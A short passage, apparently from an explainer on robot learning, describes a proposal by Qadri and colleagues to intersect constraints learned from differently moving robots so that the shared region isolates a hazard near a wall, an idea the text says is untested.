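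Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from robots that move differently, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. At 1 m/s, the constraints from Robots A and B would both forbid the last 0.1 m before the wall, and adding a more agile robot would shrink this region further. The region should approach the hazard itself, without any particular robot's stopping distance. They have not tested this. If it worked, robots could share the learned hazard, and engineers would calculate V for each new robot from its braking and movement.
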